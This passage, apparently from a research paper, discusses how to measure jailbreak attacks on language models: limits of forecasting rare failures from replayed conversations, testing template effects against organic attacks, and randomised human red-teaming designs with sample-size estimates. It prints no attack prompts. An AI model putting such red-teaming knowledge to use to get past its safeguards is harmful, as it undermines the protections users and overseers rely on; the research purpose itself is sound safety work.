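The forecasts had limits that matter for jailbreaks. A sample of a million ordinary conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The method also replays what users wrote to the old model, but an attacker who received a different reply from the new model might have continued differently. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but those experiments covered general use, not determined attackers. Outside researchers can apply the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On that data, it correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

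The strictest check on a crossed dataset would be to predict organic attacks that played no part in building it. Researchers would estimate the effects of template types and request types from the grid, use them to predict whether each new organic attempt succeeds, and compare the predictions with the outcomes. They should also test whether these predictions are more accurate than ones based on the request alone. If adding the template type doesn't improve accuracy, the measured template effects are of little use for organic attacks, however precise they are. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues are the nearest example here, but they come from replayed conversations, not a grid of templates.

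A final option is to use random assignment in human red teaming. Li and colleagues suggest that future work limit people to a single message. Researchers could go further by randomly assigning attackers to send one message or several, and to use a supplied template or their own wording. People would still adapt within those limits, but the researcher would know why the groups differed. Detecting a rise in success from 50 to 70 per cent would take about 93 attempts in each of two groups. At half an hour per attempt, that is 93 hours of work in total. The study would need more attempts if each person made several, because attempts by the same person tend to have similar results.
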